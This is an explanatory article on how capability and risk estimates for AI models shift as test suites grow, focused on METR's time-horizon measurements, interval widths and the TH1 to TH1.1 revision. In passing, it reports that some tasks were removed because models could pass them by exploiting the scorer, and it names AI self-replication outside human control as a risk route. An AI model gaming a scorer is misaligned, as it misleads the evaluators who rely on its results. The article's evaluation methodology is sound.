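# How capability and risk estimates for AI systems change as evaluation coverage grows

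## What is being estimated, and what coverage means

People mostly find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, or how dangerous it might be, by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Nobody can test a model on every task that matters, so published estimates rest on samples of tasks, and they change when testers add, replace or repair tasks. A *revision* is a change in the published estimate for a model that has not changed. For example, in March 2026 METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests AI models, corrected a mistake in its statistics, and its main estimate for some recent models fell by as much as 20%.

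Many revisions to capability and risk estimates come from growth in *evaluation coverage*, which is how widely a set of tests samples the relevant tasks, difficulties, domains, test conditions and routes to harm. Readers need to know what the original number estimated to judge whether a revision is good news, bad news or no news about a model.

### From a score to a claim about risk

A *benchmark* is a standard test for AI models, made up of a set of tasks, instructions for running them and a rule for marking the results. A *task suite* is the particular collection of tasks on which someone tests a model, and it may combine several benchmarks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) built METR's original suite of 170 tasks from 97 software tasks in the HCAST benchmark, seven machine learning research tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark, and 66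 very short tasks they wrote themselves. In one of the short tasks, which takes a person three seconds, the model picks out the shell script from a list of four file names. One of the longer tasks, which takes a person about eight hours, is to write custom code for a graphics chip so that a tool for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster. METR has since changed the suite twice, and the three versions are called TH1 (March 2025), TH1.1 (January 2026) and TH2 (November 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results.

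The *task distribution* is the wider population of tasks that a suite is meant to represent. Kwa and colleagues meant theirs to represent the skills that research and software engineering require. No complete list of such work exists to sample from at random, so how well the suite represents the population depends on the judgement of whoever chose the tasks.

A *score* describes how one model, run in one way, did on one suite of tasks, such as passing 60 of 100. The *target quantity* is what the tester wants to learn from the score, such as the success rate on the whole task distribution. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that testers often present scores as direct measurements when they are inferences. The usual practice of averaging right and wrong answers borrows a simple theory from human testing, in which the observed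 score equals a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. Jo and Wilson think AI models break this assumption. Rewording a question, changing a sampling setting or altering the surrounding instructions can shift a model's performance systematically, and repeating the test under the same conditions will not average out the shift. Benchmark makers typically write each question in only one form, so a test with a thousand questions may cover its subject well without covering variation in phrasing.

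The choice of population matters just as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for coding agents working on their own inside the company: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. If the three kinds of work are weighted equally, the average is 46%. If monitoring makes up 80% of the work and the others 10% each, the average is 69%. The agents' overall success rate is therefore undefined until the mix of work is specified.

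Even a good capability estimate is not enough to reach a conclusion about risk. In describing its plans for risk assessments, METR (2025) listed real-world impacts, extrapolation and information from the companies alongside capability evaluations. Two models with the same score on a hacking test can pose different risks if one is available to anybody and the other runs behind strict safeguards. So either the score or the judgement of risk can change without the other.

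### Task length and the success curve

The best-known quantity METR estimates is the *50% time horizon*, the task length, measured in human expert time, at which a model has a predicted success rate of one half. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

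METR measures the length of a task by timing paid, skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they do it. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours combine to two hours. If there are no usable times, METR uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this is the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1.

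These lengths are rough. METR's March 2026 analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some biases make the lengths too long, and others make them too short. The hired professionals are new to each task, so they are probably slower than someone who does that work every day. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own code base, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR also leaves failed attempts out of the average, which tends to make the lengths too short because people who give up would often have needed longer than those who finish. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raises models' horizons by 28–47%.

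With task lengths in hand, METR fits a curve to each model's record of passes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), which is one half.

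The formula is easier to read as odds. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (h/t) raised to the power β. If a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, then h/t is 4 on a 30-minute task, so the odds are four to one and the chance of success is 80%. On an eight-hour task, the odds are one to four, a 20% chance. If the slope were 0.5, the model would reach 80% on tasks of seven and a half minutes, a sixteenth of its horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

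METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable, and it gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks. Because METR fits one curve to all the results, performance on short tasks can change the estimate for long ones. A METR analyst showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, by altering the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were better than the real ones, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few odd failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its halfway point towards longer tasks.

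A two-hour horizon means that a model's success rate averages 50% across two-hour tasks, not that it has a 50% chance on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it passed every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Because tasks of similar length differ this much, the definition has to specify the population of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian take the average success rate at each human time for a given task distribution, and define the horizon as the time at which that average crosses one half. A different distribution gives a different curve, and so a different horizon for the same model.

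They also question whether human time tracks difficulty evenly. In their reanalysis, difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one would then be much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This is an issue of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures, and a larger sample of the same kinds of task would not resolve it.

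### What a confidence interval covers

A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate. The usual 95% describes the procedure that produces the range. If many testers each drew their own suite from the same task distribution and built an interval the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the target quantity.

METR has only one suite, so it simulates others with a technique called the bootstrap. A program picks families of tasks at random from the real suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then recorded attempts at those tasks. It refits the curve to this resampled data and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, around an estimate of 12 hours. The upper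 end is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving too few failures to show where its ability runs out.

Such an interval accounts for chance in which tasks and attempts were included. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its horizons, often a factor of two in each direction. The interval does not cover other errors. METR's calculation treats the human times as exact, and ErnestScribbler found that including their uncertainty widens the intervals by only 14%. An error shared across the human times would matter more. If the hired professionals were all slower or faster than the intended expert, by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. An interval computed from software tasks also cannot account for how a model would do at other kinds of work, such as laboratory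 work.

### How coverage grows

The simplest way to extend coverage is to add tasks of the kind already in the suite, which makes the estimate depend less on which tasks happened to be chosen. Running each task more times (METR's page gives six as its standard number) gives a more precise estimate of how often a model passes those tasks, but a hundred runs of one task reveal little about how the model would do on another.

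Evaluators need harder tasks to find where a model that passes nearly everything starts to fail, and easier tasks to find where a weak model does. Adding new domains covers work that the old suite left out. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so its software figures are a poor guide to any other individual field.

Coverage can also grow without new tasks, because a tester who searches harder for a good setup may find abilities the model already had. This effort to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, budget or further training, is called *elicitation*. It includes choosing a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and runs its working loop. METR tries out scaffolds on a small development set before it starts the main test.

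Testing more models adds points to the trend, but METR does not estimate a horizon for every release. In mid-2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without one. METR fits each model's curve separately, so testing a new model does not change the older models' horizons. Adding a model can change existing scores on some other measures, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

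For risk estimates, coverage includes routes to harm. Kwa and colleagues mention the autonomous development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves outside human control. A suite of programming tasks measures these risks only indirectly, so low scores on it are weak evidence that a model could not help someone make a pathogen.

### Taking a revision apart

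Any revision to an estimate can be divided into four parts. One comes from better sampling of the same quantity. The tester adds tasks from the same population or reruns the old ones, and the estimate changes, usually staying within the old interval. Another comes from a change in the quantity being estimated, because the new tasks are drawn from a different population. METR (2026) acknowledged a slight change of this sort when it released TH1.1. Such a change is hard to distinguish from better sampling unless the tester has stated what population the tasks represent.

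A third part comes from changes in test conditions or analysis, such as a new scaffold, a larger budget or a different curve. When METR tried a range of reasonable curves on Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. The last part comes from correcting errors, as in the 20% reduction of March 2026. METR's fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves too shallow and the 50% horizon too long for the strongest models. Unlike a switch between reasonable curves, correcting an error should normally bring an estimate closer to the truth, although it can also expose a second error that had been offsetting the first.

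Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, a score of 60%. The tester repairs the test conditions and reruns the same tasks, and the model passes 62. The tester then adds 50 new tasks, and the model passes 20 of them, or 40%. It has now passed 82 of 150 tasks, so its headline score is 54.7%.

The repaired conditions raised the score by 2 points, from 60% to 62%, and the new mix of tasks lowered it by 7.3 points, to 54.7%, while the model itself stayed the same. Someone who sees only the two headline scores will miss this and conclude that the model is 5.3 points worse than people thought.

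Even this split involves some judgement. The 2-point gain is two tasks out of 100, and a rerun could easily differ by that much by chance. If the repair fixed a broken scoring program, the gain corrects an error, but if it only gave the model more time, 60% and 62% are both right for their own time limits. The order of the steps also matters slightly. If the tester had also run the 50 new tasks under the old conditions and the model had passed 18, counting the change of mix first would divide the same 5.3-point fall into −8.0 from the mix and +2.7 from the conditions.

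The result was 62% on the old tasks and 40% on the new ones. If both sets were random draws from one population and the tasks were independent of one another, a gap that wide would occur only about 1% of the time. Most likely the new tasks are harder, and the headline figure of 54.7% reflects a mix of two parts old tasks to one part new that perhaps nobody chose deliberately. A tester who publishes both results next to the headline figure lets readers choose their own weights. For someone whose work is half of each kind, the figure is 51%.

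## How estimates narrow as tasks and repeat runs are added

Adding tasks from the same population or running each task more times makes an estimate more precise. A short formula shows how much each increases precision.

### Tasks against runs

Suppose a suite has k tasks, drawn at random from the task distribution, and the model attempts each of them n times. On each task the model has some true success rate, the share of attempts it would pass if the tester kept going forever. The result of a single attempt is that rate plus luck. Averaging n attempts divides the variance of the luck by n, but it does nothing about the luck of having picked that task in the first place. Averaging over k tasks then divides everything by k:

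variance of the mean score = (between-task variance)/k + (within-task variance)/(kn)

The between-task variance measures how much true success rates differ from task to task. The within-task variance measures how much results on a single task vary from run to run, averaged over the tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) calls these task heterogeneity and execution noise. The square root of the whole expression is the *standard error*, and a 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

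If a model always passes two-fifths of the tasks, always fails another two-fifths, and passes half its attempts at the rest, the between-task variance is 0.20 and the within-task variance is 0.05. With 170 tasks and eight runs of each, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. Increasing the number of tasks to 228, still with eight runs of each, lowers it to 3.0. Rerunning the original 170 tasks without limit would remove the contribution of within-task variance but lower the standard error only to 3.4. A single run of each of the 170 tasks gives 3.8, so the other seven runs reduce the error only slightly.

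The original 1,360 attempts would have given a standard error of 1.4 points if each had been at a different task. Testers rerun tasks anyway because another attempt costs far less than adding a new task. METR describes building tasks and timing people on them as very expensive.

The benefit of reruns depends on how success rates vary across tasks. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a case where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the within-task variance twice the between-task variance. Running each task twice removes a third of the total variance, running it six times removes five-ninths, and no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds. In the 0.20 and 0.05 example, reruns can remove at most a fifth.

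Tests of AI agents seem closer to the second case. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, typically ten times per task. On most tasks, the models either passed every attempt or failed every one.

Miller also warns against trying to steady scores by lowering a model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its answers are. In his example of a true-or-false test, this removes the run-to-run variance but triples the variance between questions, because a question the model used to get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right. Repeat runs could have averaged out the run-to-run variance, but they can't reduce the added variance between questions.

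The same algebra shows how far a score should move when the suite grows. If the tester keeps the results on the 170 tasks and adds 58 more from the same population, both averages include the old tasks, and the variance of the change is the old variance minus the new one. Here the standard error of the change is 1.8 points, so sampling alone would seldom move the score by more than 3.5 points, although the original interval extended almost 7 points either way. A revised score can therefore fall inside the old interval and still have moved too far for chance to be a good explanation. METR made a related point about its doubling times when it released TH1.1: its intervals describe what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, but TH1.1 shares most of its tasks with TH1.

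### Tasks that come in families

All of this assumes that tasks are independent draws. Many are not. A suite may contain ten variants of one puzzle, and a model that has the trick of one will probably pass the other nine. Survey statisticians handle this with the *design effect*. If the tasks come in families of m, then k tasks are worth about

k / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same family. If ρ is 0, every task counts in full. If ρ is 1, each family counts as one task, however many members it has.

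Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, simulated 100-problem tests from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many versions of each school maths problem from a template. The standard deviation of the score from one test to another was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with ten. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, which implies that 100 problems from ten templates give only as much information as 13 independent ones. Error bars that ignored the templates stayed about the same width as the number of templates fell from 100 to ten, and the share of them that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

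Software tasks from the same code repository were much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories, Qiu found a typical correlation of about 0.04. Even this low correlation matters with 20 tasks per repository, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random. Miller found a similar range of clustering effects in reading tests, where several questions share a passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error on one benchmark but raised it by only a tenth on another.

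METR's 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of one to 20 tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 has the influence of four unrelated tasks. This keeps large families from dominating the estimate. The confidence interval needs separate treatment, so METR's bootstrap resamples whole families before it resamples tasks and attempts.

A typical round of the bootstrap omits about 37% of the 80 families and includes others two or more times. Because the bootstrap resamples whole families, the spread of the horizons reflects the role of chance in which families METR built. Resampling the 228 tasks individually would mostly miss this variation and give an interval that was too narrow.

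However, a bootstrap can only resample what is already in the suite, and it works badly when there are few groups of tasks to resample. In Qiu's simulations, 95% intervals made by resampling whole templates contained the right answer 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench, the figure was 53% with two repositories and zero with one. Eighty families are probably enough for METR's suite as a whole. But TH1 had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so at most 14 families covered the lengths that matter most for the strongest models. The intervals for those models may therefore have been too narrow, even though they were already very wide.

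### Error bars on small tests

The usual formula for error bars relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve. Miller recommends the formula for tests with many questions, adjusted for clusters of related questions where necessary, and thinks a new test should have at least 1,000 questions. He also advises comparing two models question by question, because hard questions tend to be hard for both, so much of the chance variation cancels out in the difference between their scores.

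Many of the tests that matter for advanced models have far fewer than 1,000 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual formula for confidence intervals is unsafe below a few hundred questions. If a model passes 19 of 20 tasks, the formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%. The upper limit is impossible, and the lower limit is too high. The Wilson interval, a 1927 method designed for proportions, gives 76% to 99%. When a model passes or fails every task, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width.

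Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small tests of models whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often on smaller tests. Some of the shortfall comes from simulated models with success rates near 0% or 100%, where the bell curve fits poorly, so the intervals are more reliable for a model that scores 50 out of 100. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate too rarely. Wilson intervals did well for independent questions, as did Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a starting assumption about the success rate (the *prior*). For questions in clusters, only intervals from a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters had the right coverage at every test size.

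Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, take a more Bayesian approach. Their method, HiBayES, fits one model to all the results at once, with attempts nested inside tasks, tasks inside subject areas, and so on. The model uses results from the other areas to help estimate each one, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. This hardly changes the estimate for an area with thousands of questions, but it strongly affects the estimate for an area with only ten.

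In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The HiBayES estimate was midway between the two scores, with a much wider interval. Luettgau and colleagues describe the plain average as an overestimate, which is fair if coding and reasoning should count equally. For a user whose questions are five-sixths reasoning, 78% would be the better figure. The wider interval is easier to defend, because two areas are little evidence of a model's general ability.

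The two groups disagree about priors. Bowyer and colleagues assume at the start that every success rate is equally likely, so that the results alone determine the error bars. Luettgau and colleagues think testers usually know more than that, for example that a hard test will produce low scores, and should include that knowledge in the calculation, where others can criticise it. The choice matters a good deal with ten results but little with thousands. Some evidence suggests that the extra modelling is worthwhile on small agent tests. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the HiBayES software, reports that its estimates of how much extra reasoning helps a model were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap over clusters.

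### What happened to Claude Opus 4.5's interval

METR's revision of TH1 to TH1.1 can be used to check the theory. The 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes (interval 110 to 1,268) on the 170 tasks of TH1 and 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729) on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. Both estimates predate the March 2026 correction. Because horizons vary by factors rather than by fixed amounts, the intervals are best compared on a logarithmic scale. The ratio of the upper end to the lower end fell from 11.5 to 4.3, which makes the interval about 40% narrower on that scale.

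Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so METR's increase from 170 to 228 tasks should have narrowed the interval by about 14%. But METR also raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. If only those tasks mattered, the same rule would predict a 33% narrowing.

Long tasks matter so much because a task gives the most information about a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, when the outcome is uncertain. In METR's fit, a task's contribution is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This value is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely. A model with a five-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has a 95% chance of completing a 15-minute task, which contributes about 0.045. It takes five or six such tasks to equal one five-hour task, and they provide almost no information about how steeply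 success falls off beyond the horizon. The new long tasks provided that information. The interval shrank by 44% above the estimate and 35% below it.

METR also retested Opus 4.5 on the original 170 tasks with its new testing software, and the interval was no narrower than before, at 106 to 1,258 minutes. The difference between the predicted 33% and the actual 40% is too small to support much of a conclusion. METR repaired or removed some of the old tasks at the same time, and the upper end of the first interval depended on a few failures.

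The gain was far from uniform across models. METR gives both intervals for seven of them:

| Model | Upper end ÷ lower end, TH1 | Upper end ÷ lower end, TH1.1 | Change in width (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 | 4.3 | −40% |
| o3 | 3.4 | 2.7 | −19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.3 | 2.9 | −9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 | −1% |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −1% |
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 4.1 | 4.3 | +3% |
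| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 4.0 | 4.7 | +11% |

Only the estimates for o3 and Claude Opus 4 narrowed by close to the 14% that the task count predicts. The two GPT-4 versions have horizons of a few minutes, so adding eight-hour tasks could not narrow their estimates. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose in the same revision to a length where the suite has fewer tasks, which probably cancelled out the benefit of the additions. The number of tasks near a model's horizon is a better guide to the precision of its estimate than the size of the suite.

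### Why the highest early scores tend to fall back

If ten models all have a true ability of 150 and the test has a standard error of 5, the top scorer will get about 158 on average. Its lead is due to luck, and on a more precise test its score will probably fall back towards 150. People pay most attention to the highest scores, which are also the most likely to be inflated by luck.

If true abilities differ as well, part of a high score is real. Suppose the abilities of a group of models follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and one model scores y on a test with standard error s. The best estimate of its ability is then

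μ + (y − μ) × τ²/(τ² + s²)

This is called *shrinkage*, because it pulls the score towards the group mean. Suppose the group mean is 150, the true spread is 5 and one system scores 165. If the standard error is 5, luck and ability vary equally, so the estimate keeps half of the 15-point lead and is 157.5. If more tasks reduce the standard error to 2, the estimate keeps 86% of the lead and is 162.9. Hierarchical models like HiBayES do this automatically at every level.

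The tester still has to decide which group the model belongs to. If the group consists of last year's models, shrinkage will pull a real advance back towards their scores. The expected score for a model released that month would be fairer to shrink towards, though it assumes that the trend has continued, which may be what the tester is trying to find out. Shrinkage also reduces the average error but underrates the rare exceptional model. That trade-off is awkward for a test of dangerous abilities, and it may be better to publish the raw score with its interval and get more tasks.

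High estimates tend to fall back after a revision, but not always. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon of any model in TH1, and the revision raised that estimate by 11%.

The same selection effect applies to the tasks. Human times are noisy, so the longest recorded times tend to be overestimates. METR thinks this probably inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. A simple check, capping task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. A second check was to add increasing amounts of artificial noise to the task lengths, measure how the horizons changed, and extrapolate back to zero noise. This suggested a reduction of about 30% for the leading models, though anything from no reduction to 60% was plausible.

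### When a narrow interval is in the wrong place

That kind of error does not average out as the suite grows, because the new tasks have it too. The average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, and only the variance shrinks as k rises.

Suppose a flaw in how a tester runs or marks tasks makes every score 4 points too high. With the variances used earlier, the 95% interval is wide enough to contain the true success rate 79% of the time with 170 tasks, and about 74% of the time with 228. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error is below half a point and the interval practically never contains the true rate. Adding tasks makes the published estimate steadier from one version to the next, which people could easily mistake for greater accuracy.

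METR's suite may have several biases that adding more tasks of the same kind would not remove. METR says that, like most benchmark makers, it mainly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within a year or two, which could select for tasks that are unusually hard or easy for AI relative to people. Its tasks also have to be scored automatically. AI companies train models extensively on work that a program can score, so models may do better on such tasks than on ordinary work of the same length. Checking for these biases requires tasks that differ in the suspect feature, such as work that human experts have to score.

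The human times are a weak point, especially in TH1.1. METR had timed people on six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1, but on only five of the 31 in TH1.1, and the remaining times are estimates. The added long tasks did the most to narrow Opus 4.5's interval, but the interval doesn't account for uncertainty in their lengths.

An error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of models or the doubling time. Errors confined to long tasks matter more for these comparisons, because they affect recent models but not old ones. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if the estimated lengths of long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

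## How a new mix of tasks changes the quantity measured

When METR revised TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026, it sampled more tasks and also seems to have changed the population they came from. If the new tasks are harder or easier for AI than old tasks of the same length, the estimate measures a slightly different quantity, and further sampling will not return it to its old value.

METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also changed 53 of the tasks it kept: 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human time, and 13 got both. Only 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new suite, stayed the same. All the new tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. Most of the changes and removals addressed confusing instructions, errors in the scoring code, or tasks that a model could pass by exploiting the scorer.

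The balance between the three sources of tasks shifted too. HCAST grew from 97 tasks to 157, or from 57% of the suite to 69%. RE-Bench shrank from seven tasks to five. The number of very short tasks stayed at 66, so their share fell from 39% to 29%.

### The old and new horizons

METR re-estimated the TH1 horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had them, and published both estimates with their intervals for seven of the 14. The figures are in minutes and predate the March 2026 correction.

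| Model | Change | TH1 horizon (95% interval) | TH1.1 horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | +18% | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +7% | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
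| GPT-4 (0314 version) | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |

The horizons of the other seven models fell. OpenAI's o1 went from 41 minutes to 38, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 19 to 11, and GPT-4 Turbo from about seven to about three. Horizons therefore fell for all nine models that had been under 45 minutes and rose for all five that had been above it.

That pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the models all attempted the same tasks. If METR happened to add some unusually hard five-minute tasks, every weak model would score lower.

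METR's new estimates are "generally" within the old intervals, as its announcement states, although another passage in the announcement incorrectly describes all of them as within those intervals. The 1106 version of GPT-4, from November 2023, has a new horizon of 3.6 minutes, below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. Its old horizon of 8.5 minutes is also above the top of the new interval.

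One miss in seven would not be surprising if METR had drawn two separate suites. Two independent, equally precise estimates of the same quantity would fall outside each other's intervals about one time in six.

But 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1 in some form, so agreement between their estimates is more likely and less informative. The intervals are also wide enough to hide large changes. GPT-5's horizon could have halved or doubled and stayed inside its old interval.

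A stricter test compares how far each horizon moved with how far it should move when this many tasks are shared. If the 53 altered tasks count as old ones, the sampling formula gives a standard error for the change of about 0.6 times that of the original estimate. GPT-5's horizon should then seldom move by more than a factor of about 1.55, and it moved by almost exactly that much. The horizon of the 1106 version of GPT-4 should seldom move by more than a factor of about 1.5, but it fell by a factor of 2.4.

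If the altered tasks count as completely new, both limits rise to about 1.9. GPT-5's change then falls within the limit, but GPT-4's still exceeds it. This rough calculation treats every task as equally informative and ignores METR's change of test software, which probably accounts for some of GPT-4's fall. Even so, it suggests that something besides chance in the selection of tasks changed the weaker models' estimates.

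### A faster trend since 2023

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. The new task suite produced the same long-term trend but a steeper recent one.

| Models released since | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
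|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (TH1 values for models before 2023) |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR described progress since 2023 as 20% faster under TH1.1. More exactly, the doubling time is 21% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher. The time horizon doubles 2.8 times a year instead of 2.2, so it grows about 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold.

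METR points out that the new doubling time lies within the old interval. It is barely inside, and the old doubling time of 165 days lies outside the new interval.

The two trends since 2023 are based on slightly different sets of models because METR re-estimated so few. This seems to matter little, since a straight line through only the 14 models with both estimates shows a similar reduction in doubling time, from about 150 days on TH1 to about 120 on TH1.1.

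The trend from 2019 barely changed because METR had no TH1.1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused their TH1 horizons, which range from 2 to 36 seconds. The horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and raising the last model's horizon by 11% adds only 0.15 of a doubling.

The revision looks much bigger when measured from the 0314 version of GPT-4. Opus 4.5's lead over that version grows from 5.7 doublings on TH1 to 6.5 on TH1.1, because the estimate for GPT-4 fell while the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose. The unchanged figure of 196 days is therefore not independent support for the old trend.

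METR's doubling time, often treated as the robust part of its results, has held up better under changes in analysis than under a change of tasks. When ErnestScribbler recalculated the human times in several ways, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, even when the horizons themselves changed a lot. Changing the tasks shifted the doubling time since 2023 by 20%.

### How the population of tasks changed

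METR thinks the new tasks probably come from "a slightly different distribution of difficulty" and so reflect a slightly different trend. It sees this as a natural result of updating the pool without rigid rules for selecting tasks. It considers the new suite better overall, and thinks the improvement justifies a slight change in what the suite measures.

A small change in difficulty can produce large changes in horizons. Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon with a slope of 1, and METR doubles the number of two-hour tasks. If the model passes 70% of the new ones, its average on two-hour tasks rises from 50% to 60%, and its odds of success rise from 1 to 1.5. If the odds improve by the same factor at other lengths, the horizon rises by half, to three hours, which is about as large a change as GPT-5's.

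The pattern in the revision would follow if the new tasks of a few minutes were harder than the old ones of that length, and the new tasks of a few hours were easier. This could happen without anyone choosing the tasks for that purpose. METR notes that its roughly 230 tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours and differ in topic and messiness as well as length. The results therefore depend heavily on which types of task happen to be common at each length.

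For example, when METR left out the public tasks in TH1.1, which make up about 15% of the total, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5–10%.

The five RE-Bench tasks caused almost all of the difference. Opus 4.6 passed four of them on 86–100% of its attempts, whereas Opus 4.5 passed those four on between none and half of its attempts. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The tasks involve optimising something, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 seems especially good at that. A fair estimate is twelve hours for a population of tasks that includes this kind of work in METR's proportions, and seven hours for one that excludes it.

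A model's time horizon depends on the spread of difficulty among tasks of a given length, as well as the average. Suppose a model has an 80% chance, or four-to-one odds, of passing a typical one-hour task. If half of all one-hour tasks are easier, with odds five times better, and half are harder, with odds five times worse, the model passes 95% of the first group and 44% of the second. Its average is 70%, so its 80% horizon is shorter than an hour. At the 50% point, the gains on easier tasks and the losses on harder ones cancel out. A revision that removes unusually hard tasks could therefore lengthen 80% horizons and leave 50% horizons unchanged.

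Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR neglects this spread and overstates its 80% horizons about tenfold. But when METR tried other curves, the 80% horizons of recent models rose by up to 100%. Several of those curves follow the average pass rate at each task length, which already includes the hard tasks, so a tenfold overstatement is hard to accept if the target is the average over METR's tasks. Moss estimates that the issue shifts forecasts by about a year at most, because it changes the level of the horizons more than their growth.

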